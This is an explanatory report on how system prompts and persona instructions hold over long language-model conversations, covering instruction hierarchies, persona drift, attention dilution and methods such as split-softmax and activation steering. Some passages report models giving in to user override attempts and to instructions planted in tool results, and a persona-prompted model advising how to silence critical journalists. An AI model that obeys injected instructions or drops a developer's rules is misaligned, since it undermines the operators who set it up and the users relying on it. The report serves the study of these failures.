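# How Well System Prompts and Persona Instructions Hold Over Many Rounds of Language Model Output

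## What a system prompt does in a repeated exchange

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to set the model's role and rules. An airline might use one to tell the assistant to handle bookings, answer politely and not discuss other airlines. A persona instruction is the part of a system prompt that tells the model who to be, such as a fictional character, a profession or a set of traits. Developers usually write the system prompt once, and the conversation that follows may run to hundreds of messages.

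### One text, read again for every reply

A chat model keeps no running memory of a conversation. For each reply, the surrounding software combines the system prompt and all the messages since into one text, called the context, which the model processes and continues. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, stores the history on Anthropic's servers so that the developer sends only the new messages, but the model still has only the transcript to work from.

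The earlier replies in a transcript need not have come from the model. Anthropic tells developers that they may write assistant messages themselves, and the model has no private record to check them against. A persona can also be lost between requests. OpenAI warns in its guide to text generation that the "instructions" setting covers only one response, so a developer who links requests together on OpenAI's servers has to resend the instructions each time or the next context will lack them. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, software in ChatGPT truncates conversations that have grown too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. Some products save notes from earlier conversations as "memory", but those notes also have to enter the context as text before they can affect a reply.

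Markers divide the context into messages and label each one with a role: system, user, assistant, or tool (for program output). The markers are part of the same text as the messages. When Anthropic introduced system prompts for Claude 2.1, the programmer Willison (2023) noted with some surprise that the system prompt was just the text before the first "Human:" label.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, put the whole arrangement into one line:

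*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the reply in round *t*, where a round is one message and its reply. The function *f* is the trained model, *p* is the system prompt, *u*ₜ is the user's new message, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of all earlier messages and replies. After each round, the software adds the new message and its reply to the history. So *p* stays as the developer wrote it while *h* grows, and the model wrote much of *h*. A process in which a model's output, or the reaction to it, becomes part of its next input is called a generation loop.

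### The instruction and the training behind it

In that formula, both *p* and *f* can give a reply its character. *f* can do so because training gives the model a character before any developer writes a prompt.

After its first training, a model will continue any text in any voice. Companies then train it further on conversations in which, as OpenAI puts it in the *Model Spec*, the model is designed to play only one participant, the assistant. This produces the default persona, the helpful-assistant character a user meets when nobody has assigned another role. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long account of the character it aims for, that training Claude even on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. If that is right, the default persona is a general disposition, and a persona instruction has to work against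 it in every reply. A system prompt can also shape the default persona. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by changing its system prompt.

Training also teaches the model which instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks them in five levels, from highest to lowest: root rules, which OpenAI fixes in the *Model Spec* and nobody can override in a conversation; system messages, which only OpenAI can send; developer messages; user messages; and guidelines, which are defaults of tone and style that context alone can override. What most people call a system prompt is, at OpenAI, a developer message. According to OpenAI's interface reference, the label changed with its o1 models. The company compares developer messages to a function in a programming language and user messages to its arguments, since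 the developer defines the rules and the user supplies the material they apply to. OpenAI last revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and its release notes mention no change to the order.

Two further provisions matter for long exchanges: a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal rank, and the model's own previous messages have no authority. Tool outputs also have none unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Anthropic's scheme is broadly similar, and the instructions that count come from operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. A developer can also insert a system message partway through a conversation with Claude, and it has the same authority as the one at the top.

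The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company usually writes it for behaviour up to three months ahead, and its production models do not yet fully match it, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt's rule 84.6% of the time. They followed the same kinds of rule 96.6% of the time when the user asked for nothing contrary, so most of the shortfall comes from the conflict. Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, kept the rule in 98.3% of cases, and the open model Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%.

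Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time but obeyed a ban on calling any tool only 53.2% of the time. Wording mattered too. On a matched set of conflicts, adding clauses that told the model to ignore override attempts raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When a developer reports that a system prompt "didn't work", the prompt may have been weakly written.

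*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the system label itself has an effect or models merely follow whichever instruction is easier. The study used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) and answering in plain prose. It compared putting one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with putting both in the user's message. Three of eight open models were more likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system prompt, with the largest effect in Gemma 4 31B. Placement made almost no difference for two others, one of which, Gemma 3 27B, has a template that folds system text into the user's message, which would explain its result. The remaining three followed an instruction *less* often when it was in the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt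 in only 10% of conflicts, although it could follow nearly every one of the instructions when nothing opposed them. These are mostly small models, and the rules concern format and style, but the result fits the view that roles are stretches of marked text and that a marker's effect depends on training.

### How one reply becomes evidence for the next

Suppose a school sets up a language model as a tutor and instructs it to teach by asking questions and never give the answer. In the first round, a student asks how to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20, and the model asks her what she could subtract from both sides. The context now contains the instruction and one reply that follows it.

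In the second round the student writes that her bus leaves in four minutes and she just needs the number. Suppose the model tells her that *x* is 5. In the third round she sends a new equation, 2*x* − 7 = 9, without a plea. The transcript now contains an instruction against giving answers, one reply that followed it and a more recent reply that broke it. Because the model predicts how a text continues, the recent reply may make another direct answer more likely. If the model had instead asked her in the second round what 15 divided by 3 is, the transcript would contain two replies that followed the instruction, and a third question would be the natural continuation.

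The lapse may still affect later output, even though assistant messages have no authority in OpenAI's ranking. The ranking determines which text the model should treat as an instruction, but the other text stays in the context, and examples can shape a persona without any instruction. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a few biographical examples without telling it to play anyone, and the model introduced itself as Lord Voldemort. The researchers chose those examples, so the result applies to a model's own lapses only by analogy.

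One lapse does not have to lead to another. The instruction is still there in every round, and the student might complain that the tutor is supposed to make her think, and her complaint would enter the context too. Whether these reminders outweigh earlier lapses over many rounds has to be measured, as does the effect of the prompt's shrinking share of the context. Researchers use "persona drift" for gradual movement away from the assigned or default persona, and "instruction drift" for the same movement measured on a checkable rule, such as answering in French.

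### Three kinds of loop

When a model talks with a person, the person writes half of the new text in each round and can steer the model back into character or out of it.

When two models talk to each other, that outside source is gone. Each model's reply enters the other's context as a user message, so one model's lapse becomes part of the other's prompt, and neither model has a purpose of its own to return to. Such experiments are easy to run at any length but harder to interpret. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that earlier studies of this design mix the effect of a long dialogue with the effect of two models influencing each other.

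An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or searching the web. The model writes a tool call, the software carries it out and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn, so one request from a person can set off a long series of steps with no further human text. The agent has to use the results without following instructions in them, and models do this less reliably than they resist a user. In the tests by McCauley and colleagues, models held to the user's task against instructions planted in tool results 69.6% of the time on average, 15 points below their score against contradicting users. Ordinary results contain no planted instructions, but their successes, failures and error messages are also reactions to what the model did. Long agent sessions also outgrow the context, and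 many systems then use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. The system prompt is then the only source for any part of the agent's role that the summary omits.

### How researchers measure persistence

The basic tool is the probe, a test question that researchers put to the model at a chosen point in a conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points from the empty history to the full dialogue, and asked the same test questions at each point. Each question goes to a copy of the conversation, so neither it nor its answer affects later rounds. One limitation is that the user's lines came from a prepared list, so the simulated user never reacts to what the model has said.

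The phrasing of a probe can greatly affect the result. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the character of Voldemort and scored how often it gave an in-story explanation for its knowledge of modern things. The score was 0.94 with leading questions and 0.55 with open ones.

A short program can check whether a reply is in French or in valid JSON. For anything less definite, most researchers use a judge model, a second language model that grades replies against written criteria. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had one rate each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style and on staying in character. One of the researchers also rated 250 responses by hand, and these ratings agreed with the judge's at 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. McCauley and colleagues found complete agreement between their judge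 and human labels on 300 responses, but their judge only had to decide whether each reply passed or failed. A judge's scores for style should have wider error bars than its verdicts on broken rules.

Researchers also use personality questionnaires to measure how well a model keeps to its persona, usually the Big Five Inventory, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They interview the model in its role and compute how far its scores are from those on record for the character. The questionnaire is easy to repeat, but a model's answers about itself can differ from how it behaves.

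The last tool is a comparison with the same model given no persona (*p* is empty). Without this comparison, a falling score is ambiguous. If answers get worse in both conditions, the long context is probably the cause. If the answers given with the persona become increasingly like those given without it, the model is returning to its default persona.

### Three questions inside the word "reliable"

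Most tests of system prompts examine whether the instruction works at first. These include McCauley and colleagues' tests, each of which has a single user message.

*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites some work in which the effects of those instructions held up over longer interactions and other work in which they became unstable over many turns. A high score in the first round therefore doesn't show how well a model will follow its instructions in the fiftieth. McCauley and colleagues caution that simply adding turns to a test like theirs would not isolate the cause of a decline, because task difficulty, context length and accumulated history would all change together.

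A system prompt can change a model's behaviour as well as its style. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues gave models personas by several methods and scored separately how fully each model spoke as the character and how far its behaviour moved on questions of value. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Voldemort in nearly the same words whichever method they used. But when they asked how a leader can silence critical journalists, the version built from examples declined to help, while the version with a two-sentence system prompt advised turning the public against the journalists' words. The depth of adoption under a system prompt also varied by model. On a scale from 0 to 1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35, which the researchers tentatively attribute to Anthropic's character and safety training.

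Most of these configurations were sampled eight times per question, and the behaviour score measures little besides movement towards harm. A Marie Curie persona therefore scored near zero even though the model had adopted it deeply. A character who is supposed to be harmless needs a test specific to the role. For the tutor, that test is whether the student gets the answer.

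## Two chatbots talking for eight rounds, and the attention explanation

Evidence that chatbots stray from their system prompts in long conversations was mostly anecdotal when Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a test for it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They also proposed that the model gives less and less weight to the prompt as the conversation grows, an explanation that later work often takes as its starting point. It seems partly right, but the better evidence for it came two years later, from a different kind of experiment.

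### The eight-round test

The researchers wrote 100 system prompts containing five kinds of instruction: to give multiple-choice responses, play a character, format answers in a set pattern, remember particular facts or speak a particular language. Each prompt had a probe and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe was a question about what to do in London as a tourist, and the program returned a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. Other probes made the instruction harder to follow. A model told to be joyful had to describe its most disappointing experience, and a sentiment analyser scored the reply.

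Li and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the agent under test, each with its own system prompt. The user copy opened with a stock question, such as one asking for the agent's view of celebrity culture. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with the probe and had the agent answer again. They did this for 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts.

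The agent's average score fell gradually over the eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo kept to its prompt better but still lost 10%.

In a side experiment, the researchers tested an agent with the probe for its partner's instruction. For example, if one agent was told to speak French and its partner to be joyful, the first agent might have to describe a disappointment while the program scored the answer for joy. Scores on the partner's instruction rose over the rounds, although the agent had never seen that instruction, only messages from a partner following it. Those messages made up a growing part of the agent's context.

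Some of the decline may come from the partner chatbot rather than the length of the conversation. Li and colleagues also ran the test with the partner's system prompt empty and concluded that the partner's instruction did not account for the drift. But even without a system prompt, the partner still has a default persona, and its messages make up half the transcript.

Both models date from 2023 and are far less capable than current ones, so the size of their decline is mainly of historical interest. Newer models still decline, though. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a system prompt told the open model Qwen3-8B to work a given concept into its replies. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71% over 20 rounds. According to a summary in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette,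 Hard and colleagues, 2026) found that compliance declines in several model architectures as conversations get longer.

### Thirty-six questions, with a persona and without

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, studied personality instead of checkable rules. They had pairs of models work through 36 personal questions that psychologists had used to create closeness between people, on subjects such as friendship, regret and death. Both models answered each question, making 36 rounds per conversation. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the researchers gave the models 14 questionnaires containing 40 subscales. They counted a subscale as stable if its scores showed no statistically significant change.

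Nine models first did this without a persona. Within each model family, the smallest version was the most stable. Llama 3.1 8B was stable on 23 of the 40 subscales, the 70B version on 6 and the 405B version on 7. In the transcripts, small models tended to answer as an AI and explain the concept in question, while large ones made up details about their own lives. Choi and colleagues think these inventions influenced later answers, which may explain why the larger models were less stable.

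The researchers next assigned personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both of which had drifted a great deal. Half the personas were emotionally sensitive and empathetic, and they expected these to adapt to their conversation partner. The other half were outgoing and goal-oriented.

| Stable subscales, out of 40 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5 | 7 |
| Outgoing, goal-oriented persona | 2 | 16 |
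| Sensitive, empathetic persona | 6 | 10 |

A persona made Llama more stable and had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Even Llama's gain may be partly an artefact of sample size, because Choi and colleagues ran 10 conversations for each group of personas and 20 without one, and a change is less likely to reach significance in a smaller sample. A more basic problem is that the test measures only whether the scores moved, so a model that never followed its persona could count as perfectly stable.

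### What attention does, and the prompt's share of it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the step in which one token's hidden state takes in information from the others. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head does the following when the model is about to produce a new token:

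1. It computes a vector called a query from the newest token's hidden state, and a key and a value from the hidden state of every token so far.
2. It multiplies the query with each key, which gives each token a score.
3. It applies a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights. They are all positive and add up to 1.
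4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights and writes the result into the newest token's hidden state.

Because the weights add up to 1, every new token takes some weight from the tokens already there. Li and colleagues measured what is left for the system prompt:

π(*t*) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on token *i* at step *t*, and the system prompt is the first *n* tokens. If π(*t*) is 0.4, then 40% of the head's attention weight is on the prompt.

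If every token had the same attention score, the system prompt's share of attention would be its length divided by the length of the whole context, so each new round would dilute it. With a 200-token system prompt and 300 new tokens per round, the share would be 200/500, or 40%, after one round, 7.7% after eight rounds, and 0.66% after a hundred.

Li and colleagues tracked π(*t*) through 12 conversations and found that the prompt's share stayed almost flat within each reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Simple dilution would instead lower the share continuously. If the model wrote half of the first round's 300 tokens, the share would fall from 57% to 40% while it was writing. The drops between replies seemed to come from the user's message, with the model's own text contributing very little.

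Li and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for this. The vectors for the prompt's tokens point in similar directions, so they lie within a narrow cone. In a simplified transformer (the type of network behind these models), they proved that whatever the model writes from there stays close to that cone. A user's words can point elsewhere, which widens the cone and leaves the prompt with a smaller part of it. This explanation fits the plateaus, but the mathematics for the user's side differs greatly from a real chat. It treats the user's tokens as random directions, and guarantees that they will spread over the whole space only if there are more than four tokens per dimension. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so that would take about 33,000 tokens, far more than eight ordinary rounds contain.

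The attention measurement was also narrow, since the published curves come from a single head in LLaMA2-7B, while the drift result comes from the 70B model. When Li and colleagues compared the 7B model before and after its training on human feedback, they found that training raised the prompt's share of attention, but that share still declined. They acknowledged showing only that falling attention and drift occur together.

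### Two prompts followed by the same text

Testing whether dilution causes anything requires separating the prompt's influence from that of the text that follows it. Xiang (2026) did this in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* by following two different prompts with the same human-written passage and comparing the model's hidden states at the same point in that passage. Any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, the texts would have differed, and so would the hidden states, even if the prompt no longer had any direct influence.

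The main set contained 400 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed by one word, were paraphrases or translations of each other, or were unrelated. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The passages were 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

The difference between the hidden states shrank roughly as *t*⁻ᵅ, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. When *t* grows tenfold, an α of 0.6 reduces the difference to about a quarter, whereas an α of 1, which uniform attention approaches, would reduce it to a tenth.

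The exponent depended little on how much the prompts differed. In the deepest layer measured in the smallest Pythia model, it was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change. If that carries over to system prompts, a vivid persona instruction would leave a larger trace than a bland one at first, but both traces would fade at about the same rate. Extrapolating to very long conversations is risky because the fading slowed at the longest distances in the Qwen models, and Xiang could only partly explain why.

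Untrained networks lost the prompt more slowly, with exponents of about 0.2 to 0.5, because a prompt can affect a late token indirectly. An intermediate token takes in some information from the prompt, and the late token gets that information from the intermediate one. Xiang calls this relay. In the deeper layers of an untrained Pythia model, relay supplied most of the difference that remained at the end of the passage. Training weakened relay within roughly the first billion tokens.

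Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference in the final layer:

δ(*t*) ≤ *C* · *P* · (*L* + ln *t*)ᴸ⁻¹ / *t*

*P* is the length of the longer prompt, *L* is the number of layers and *C* is a constant that depends on the model's weights. The proof relies on dilution, since the prompt occupies only *P* of the *P* + *t* positions. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most Δ, no token can have more than *e*^Δ times an equal share of the weight, so the prompt's total share must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. Each further layer can relay the prompt's influence, but this slows the decline by at most one logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the attention scores are bounded and that the hidden states do not come too close to zero before the model rescales them. Under those conditions, and with the same intervening text, the prompt's effect on the next token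 eventually vanishes.

"Eventually" may be a very long time. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap between the highest and lowest scores was 17 or 18, and *e*¹⁷ is about 24 million. With a gap that large, the limit on the attention share of the 200-token prompt in the example above would fall below 100% only after several billion tokens. The measurements stop at about 2,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't constrain the results at those lengths, and it neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7. It also covers only one token at a time, so it doesn't show whether many small effects add up over a long reply.

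The more persuasive evidence comes from an intervention in which Xiang cancelled the dilution by raising the prompt's attention scores as the text grew. In the deepest layer measured in Pythia-160m, this cut the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang applied the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt, which cut the exponent only to 0.53. Strengthening attention to the prompt in particular therefore slows the fading, a causal link that Li and colleagues could only suggest. However, the experiment measured hidden states in a tiny model without chat training, and did not test whether a persona persists in a model's output.

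### From hidden states to output

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, applied much the same method to the probabilities from which a model picks its words. They had a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without assistant training, write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed each poem back in under another prompt and recorded the probability the model now assigned to each token. One of these prompts only reworded the request for a poem, while the other presented the poem as finished and asked for a rating.

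Rewording the request shifted the probabilities by 0.010 on average, and asking for a rating shifted them by 0.034. The larger shift fell as the poem went on, from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth on a fitted curve.

That curve is an exponential, whereas Xiang's is a power law. The two are hard to tell apart over a hundred tokens, but after a hundred rounds an exponential leaves almost nothing and a power law leaves a little. The poems can't show whether any of the effect remains, because the fit is compatible with a permanent remainder of anything from zero to 0.017. When Marklová and colleagues repeated the experiment on four more models, the shift faded in all of them, but in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B it stayed clearly larger than the shift from rewording alone, so some models may keep part of a prompt's effect for much longer than others.

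### Why attention weights are a poor guide

Xiang found that one mostly can't read the prompt's influence directly off π(*t*). Trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on certain delimiters, which researchers call attention sinks. These tokens carry no information specific to the prompt, but π(*t*) still counts their weight if they are part of the system prompt. It also misses relay, in which the prompt's information arrives through an intermediate token, because weight on that token doesn't count as weight on the prompt.

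In Pythia-160m, the attention weight on the prompt predicted the fading only during a short period early in training. Xiang also tried to adjust each attention head so that its weight on a typical prompt token stopped declining. In the fully trained model, the prompt's trace then grew along the passage instead of staying level, and the model became much worse at predicting text. So the plateaus that Li and colleagues saw within each reply do not show that the prompt's influence held steady there.

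Falling attention to the prompt may still be useful as a warning sign. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) combines it with hidden-state drift and the model's uncertainty about the next token. In nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, the combined index predicted declining task performance with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attention to the prompt has the largest weight in the index, but the researchers chose the weights in advance and don't claim that the weights reflect how well each signal predicts failure by itself.

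### How a persona can outlast its instruction

Chatbots stay in character better than we would expect if the prompt's direct influence fades within a few thousand tokens. Another of Xiang's experiments suggests how. In this one, the models wrote their own continuations, and a simple classifier was used to predict which of two prompts a text had started from, based on the words in a late stretch of it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still detect the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m (chance is 0.5).

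Yet the language left no especially lasting trace in the hidden states. When the text after the prompt was the same, the trace of a change of language faded about as fast as that of a one-word change. The language persisted because the prompt made the first words more likely to be French, and the model then continued a French text. Even so, in Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts per scene changed language partway through, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language. The experiment covered only three scenes, but it fits what Li and colleagues saw when an agent took on its partner's manner, even though the partner's system prompt reached the agent only through the partner's messages.

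A persona that shows in every reply, such as a dialect or a strong mood, should benefit more from this than an instruction that leaves no mark on ordinary replies. For example, an airline's assistant that must not discuss other airlines may go forty rounds without anyone asking about them, so none of its replies would demonstrate the rule. If this is right, such a rule depends on the prompt's direct influence when someone finally asks. None of these experiments tested such a case.

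### Forcing weight back onto the prompt

Li and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from their explanation: if the model gives the prompt too little weight, one can give it more. Their method, split-softmax, changes the attention weights after the model has computed them:

α′ᵢ = αᵢ · π(*t*)ᵏ / π(*t*) for tokens in the system prompt

α′ᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − π(*t*)ᵏ) / (1 − π(*t*)) for all other tokens

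The setting *k* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 nothing changes, and smaller values shift more weight to the prompt. The new weights still add up to 1, and the prompt's tokens keep the same proportions among themselves. With *k* at 0.5, the prompt's share becomes the square root of what it was. In the example, this raises the share after eight rounds from 7.7% to 28%, and the share after a hundred rounds from 0.66% to 8%.

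The researchers compared this with two alternatives. System prompt repetition inserts the system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

log *p̂* = log *p*₀ + *a* (log *p*₁ − log *p*₀)

Here *p*₁ is the next-token probability with the prompt, *p*₀ the probability without it, and *a* is at least 1.

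Any of the three methods can make a model follow its prompt more closely if applied strongly enough, but the model's other abilities suffer. Li and colleagues therefore also asked questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in the middle of the conversations, and compared the methods at settings that reduced accuracy by about the same amount. With all three, accuracy fell as stability rose. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model as stable as the other two did, or more stable, on average.

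The average doesn't show how each method's performance changed over the rounds, which matters for long exchanges. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly after that. Split-softmax was strongest early in the conversation, while repetition was strongest in the later rounds. Repetition takes up a lot of the context, but anyone who can send a message can use it, whereas split-softmax requires access to the model's internals. The comparison used only twenty pairings of five prompts, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

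Several later methods differ mainly in where they add the weight. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of them. PASTA reduces the weight on everything except the instruction in selected heads, while InstABoost, the paper's own method, adds a fixed amount to the instruction's scores in every head. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), intervenes only when the instruction's share of the weight falls below a target. In one example with a 10% target, Qwen2.5 7B followed a ban on discussing investments that it had broken without SpotLight. With an extreme target, its output became incoherent.

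Which attention heads are changed may matter as much as how much they are changed. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) applied the split-softmax formula to a relevant passage in the context instead of a system prompt. Changing 20 well-chosen heads raised accuracy from 0.59 to as much as 0.916, and reducing the passage's weight in such heads lowered it to 0.32. *SinkTrack* (2026) uses the first token, an attention sink that models already weight heavily, and writes information from the instruction into that token's representation.

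Most of these tests don't involve long conversations, but Xiang ran a small one that does. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was instructed to answer only in French while a user asked in English for one chapter of a story after another, over eight rounds. With no boost to the prompt, it stayed in French from start to finish in 78% of conversations. Boosts that grew with the length of the text raised this to 84% at the lower strength and 91% at the higher, and constant boosts of the same average size gave 84% and 88%. With 32 conversations per condition these are only trends, but they give no reason to prefer a boost that tracks the dilution over a constant one. In another test, with one long reply of fixed length, boosting the prompt had the side effect of raising the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of that text was filler after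 the story had ended.

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states rather than its attention, usually by adding a vector for the desired trait at every token. Because the vector is added afresh each time, a longer conversation doesn't dilute it. *DIAL* (2026) found that this kind of steering maintained a concept over ten rounds better than a prompt did, even when the user restated the prompt in every round. Other results are mixed. The method proposed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* had overtaken the system prompt by the twentieth round, but an older steering method in the same test fell from 36% to 10% as its output became repetitive. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) tested steering with occupational roles in conversations of up to 30 rounds. Steering beat prompting in the late rounds on a Qwen model, but on a Llama model, none of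 the 103 tested combinations of steering location and strength improved average adherence to the role.

### Changing how the model receives its instructions

In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the context itself and treat instructions as a separate kind of text. They distinguish three ways a long history does harm: early errors spread into later replies, the model's wordy output crowds out the user's instructions, and the current topic displaces rules that apply to every topic. A rule such as "start every answer with the letter O" is especially easy to lose because it doesn't resemble a new question, so software that searches the history for passages relevant to that question will miss it.

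Their system therefore uses a small classifier to pick out standing instructions, which it keeps word for word at the start of every context. From the rest of the conversation, it includes closely related exchanges as text, includes loosely related ones with the model's reply compressed into a few vectors, and leaves out unrelated ones until they are relevant to a later question. The 2025 paper blamed ordinary attention for giving every token equal weight, which is not how attention works. The revised version, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead suggests the layout of the context as the cause, as a working hypothesis.

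On a benchmark with conversations of more than 60 turns, a judge model gave the system an average score of 7.36 out of 10, compared with 6.32 for Mistral 7B with the full history and 5.03 with only the five most recent exchanges. The system also cut the average response time from 27 seconds with the full history to 9. It made no real difference on two-turn conversations, as one would expect if the trouble comes from accumulated history.

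In a separate test of standing instructions, removing the instruction store cut the adherence score from 8.18 to 1.95. The rest of the system still chose old exchanges by their relevance to the latest question, so without the store, the instruction would often have been missing from the context. The drop shows how much adherence can suffer when a context manager treats an instruction as one more old message. This is a different failure from the fading that Li and colleagues and Xiang measured with the prompt still in place.

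## Fictional characters and standing rules over fifty to a hundred rounds

When two chatbots talk to each other, some of the drift may come from the partner. *Persistent Personas?*, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, avoided this by taking every user message from a fixed list. In conversations that ran to 102 rounds, models playing a fictional character still drifted towards the way they answer with no character. In a separate benchmark, SEQUOR, adherence to plainer instructions, such as avoiding the word "and", also declined over 50 rounds.

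### A hundred rounds with a scripted user

The researchers tested a small and a large model from each of three open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron), as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. The system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model to stay in role and not to reveal that it was an AI, even if the user asked. Each model was also tested without a persona as a baseline.

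Each character went through two kinds of conversation. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews, with questions such as what the character does at weekends or would do after winning the lottery. Goal-oriented dialogues used questions that real people had put to chatbots, including requests for a shortbread recipe and a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers generated each dialogue twice, with the questions in a different order, which made 36 long conversations per model.

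They then posed test questions at ten points in each conversation, the first before any dialogue. This method, which they call dialogue conditioning, can use one long conversation for all the questions instead of generating a new one for each. The test set included 44 personality questions, between 129 and 272 questions about the character's own life and expertise, 310 general tasks, 294 tasks with a checkable constraint and 450 questions about safety.

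Gaston, HAL and the model with no persona all received the same fixed list of requests, whatever they had replied before. This separates the effect of the conversation's length from the behaviour of a second model. If their answers to the same test question differ, the cause has to be the system prompt or the replies the model wrote under it, and the design doesn't separate the two.

Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the character description was present for every reply and lack of space can't explain the results. The longest conversations took up between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and every model's window held at least 131,000. Nemotron 49B came closest to its limit, using 96,000 of 131,000 tokens, while Gemini used less than a tenth of its one million.

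### How quickly the characters faded

The judge model scored the replies within the conversations on knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three scores fell in both the task conversations and the interviews. In the task conversations, they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly worse only in the final rounds. A decline by round 7 is early enough to affect ordinary use, whereas 102 rounds is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs.

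The personality test gave a similar result. As the conversations went on, the models' Big Five scores moved away from the character's recorded scores and towards those of the same model without a persona. Answers to questions about the character's life also got worse. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and at every later cut point it preferred the model's answer less often than at the start.

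The conversation scores may overstate how much better the characters did in interviews. They compare replies to different requests, and it is harder to be recognisably Gaston in a shortbread recipe than in a story about his childhood. The test questions are a fairer comparison because they were the same after both kinds of conversation, and their results are mixed. Personality scores were significantly closer to the baseline after task conversations than after interviews. But the two kinds of conversation mostly didn't differ in how far those scores were from the character's recorded scores, or in the quality of answers about the character's life.

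The judge also agreed with a human rater much more on some of these tasks than on others. Kappa averaged 0.65 overall, but it was 0.96 for whether a reply refused a request, 0.44 for questions about the character's life and only 0.12 for general tasks. On the 1-to-5 scores for the conversations, judge and human gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. This agreement is good enough to detect a trend over many replies, but not to conclude much about any single one.

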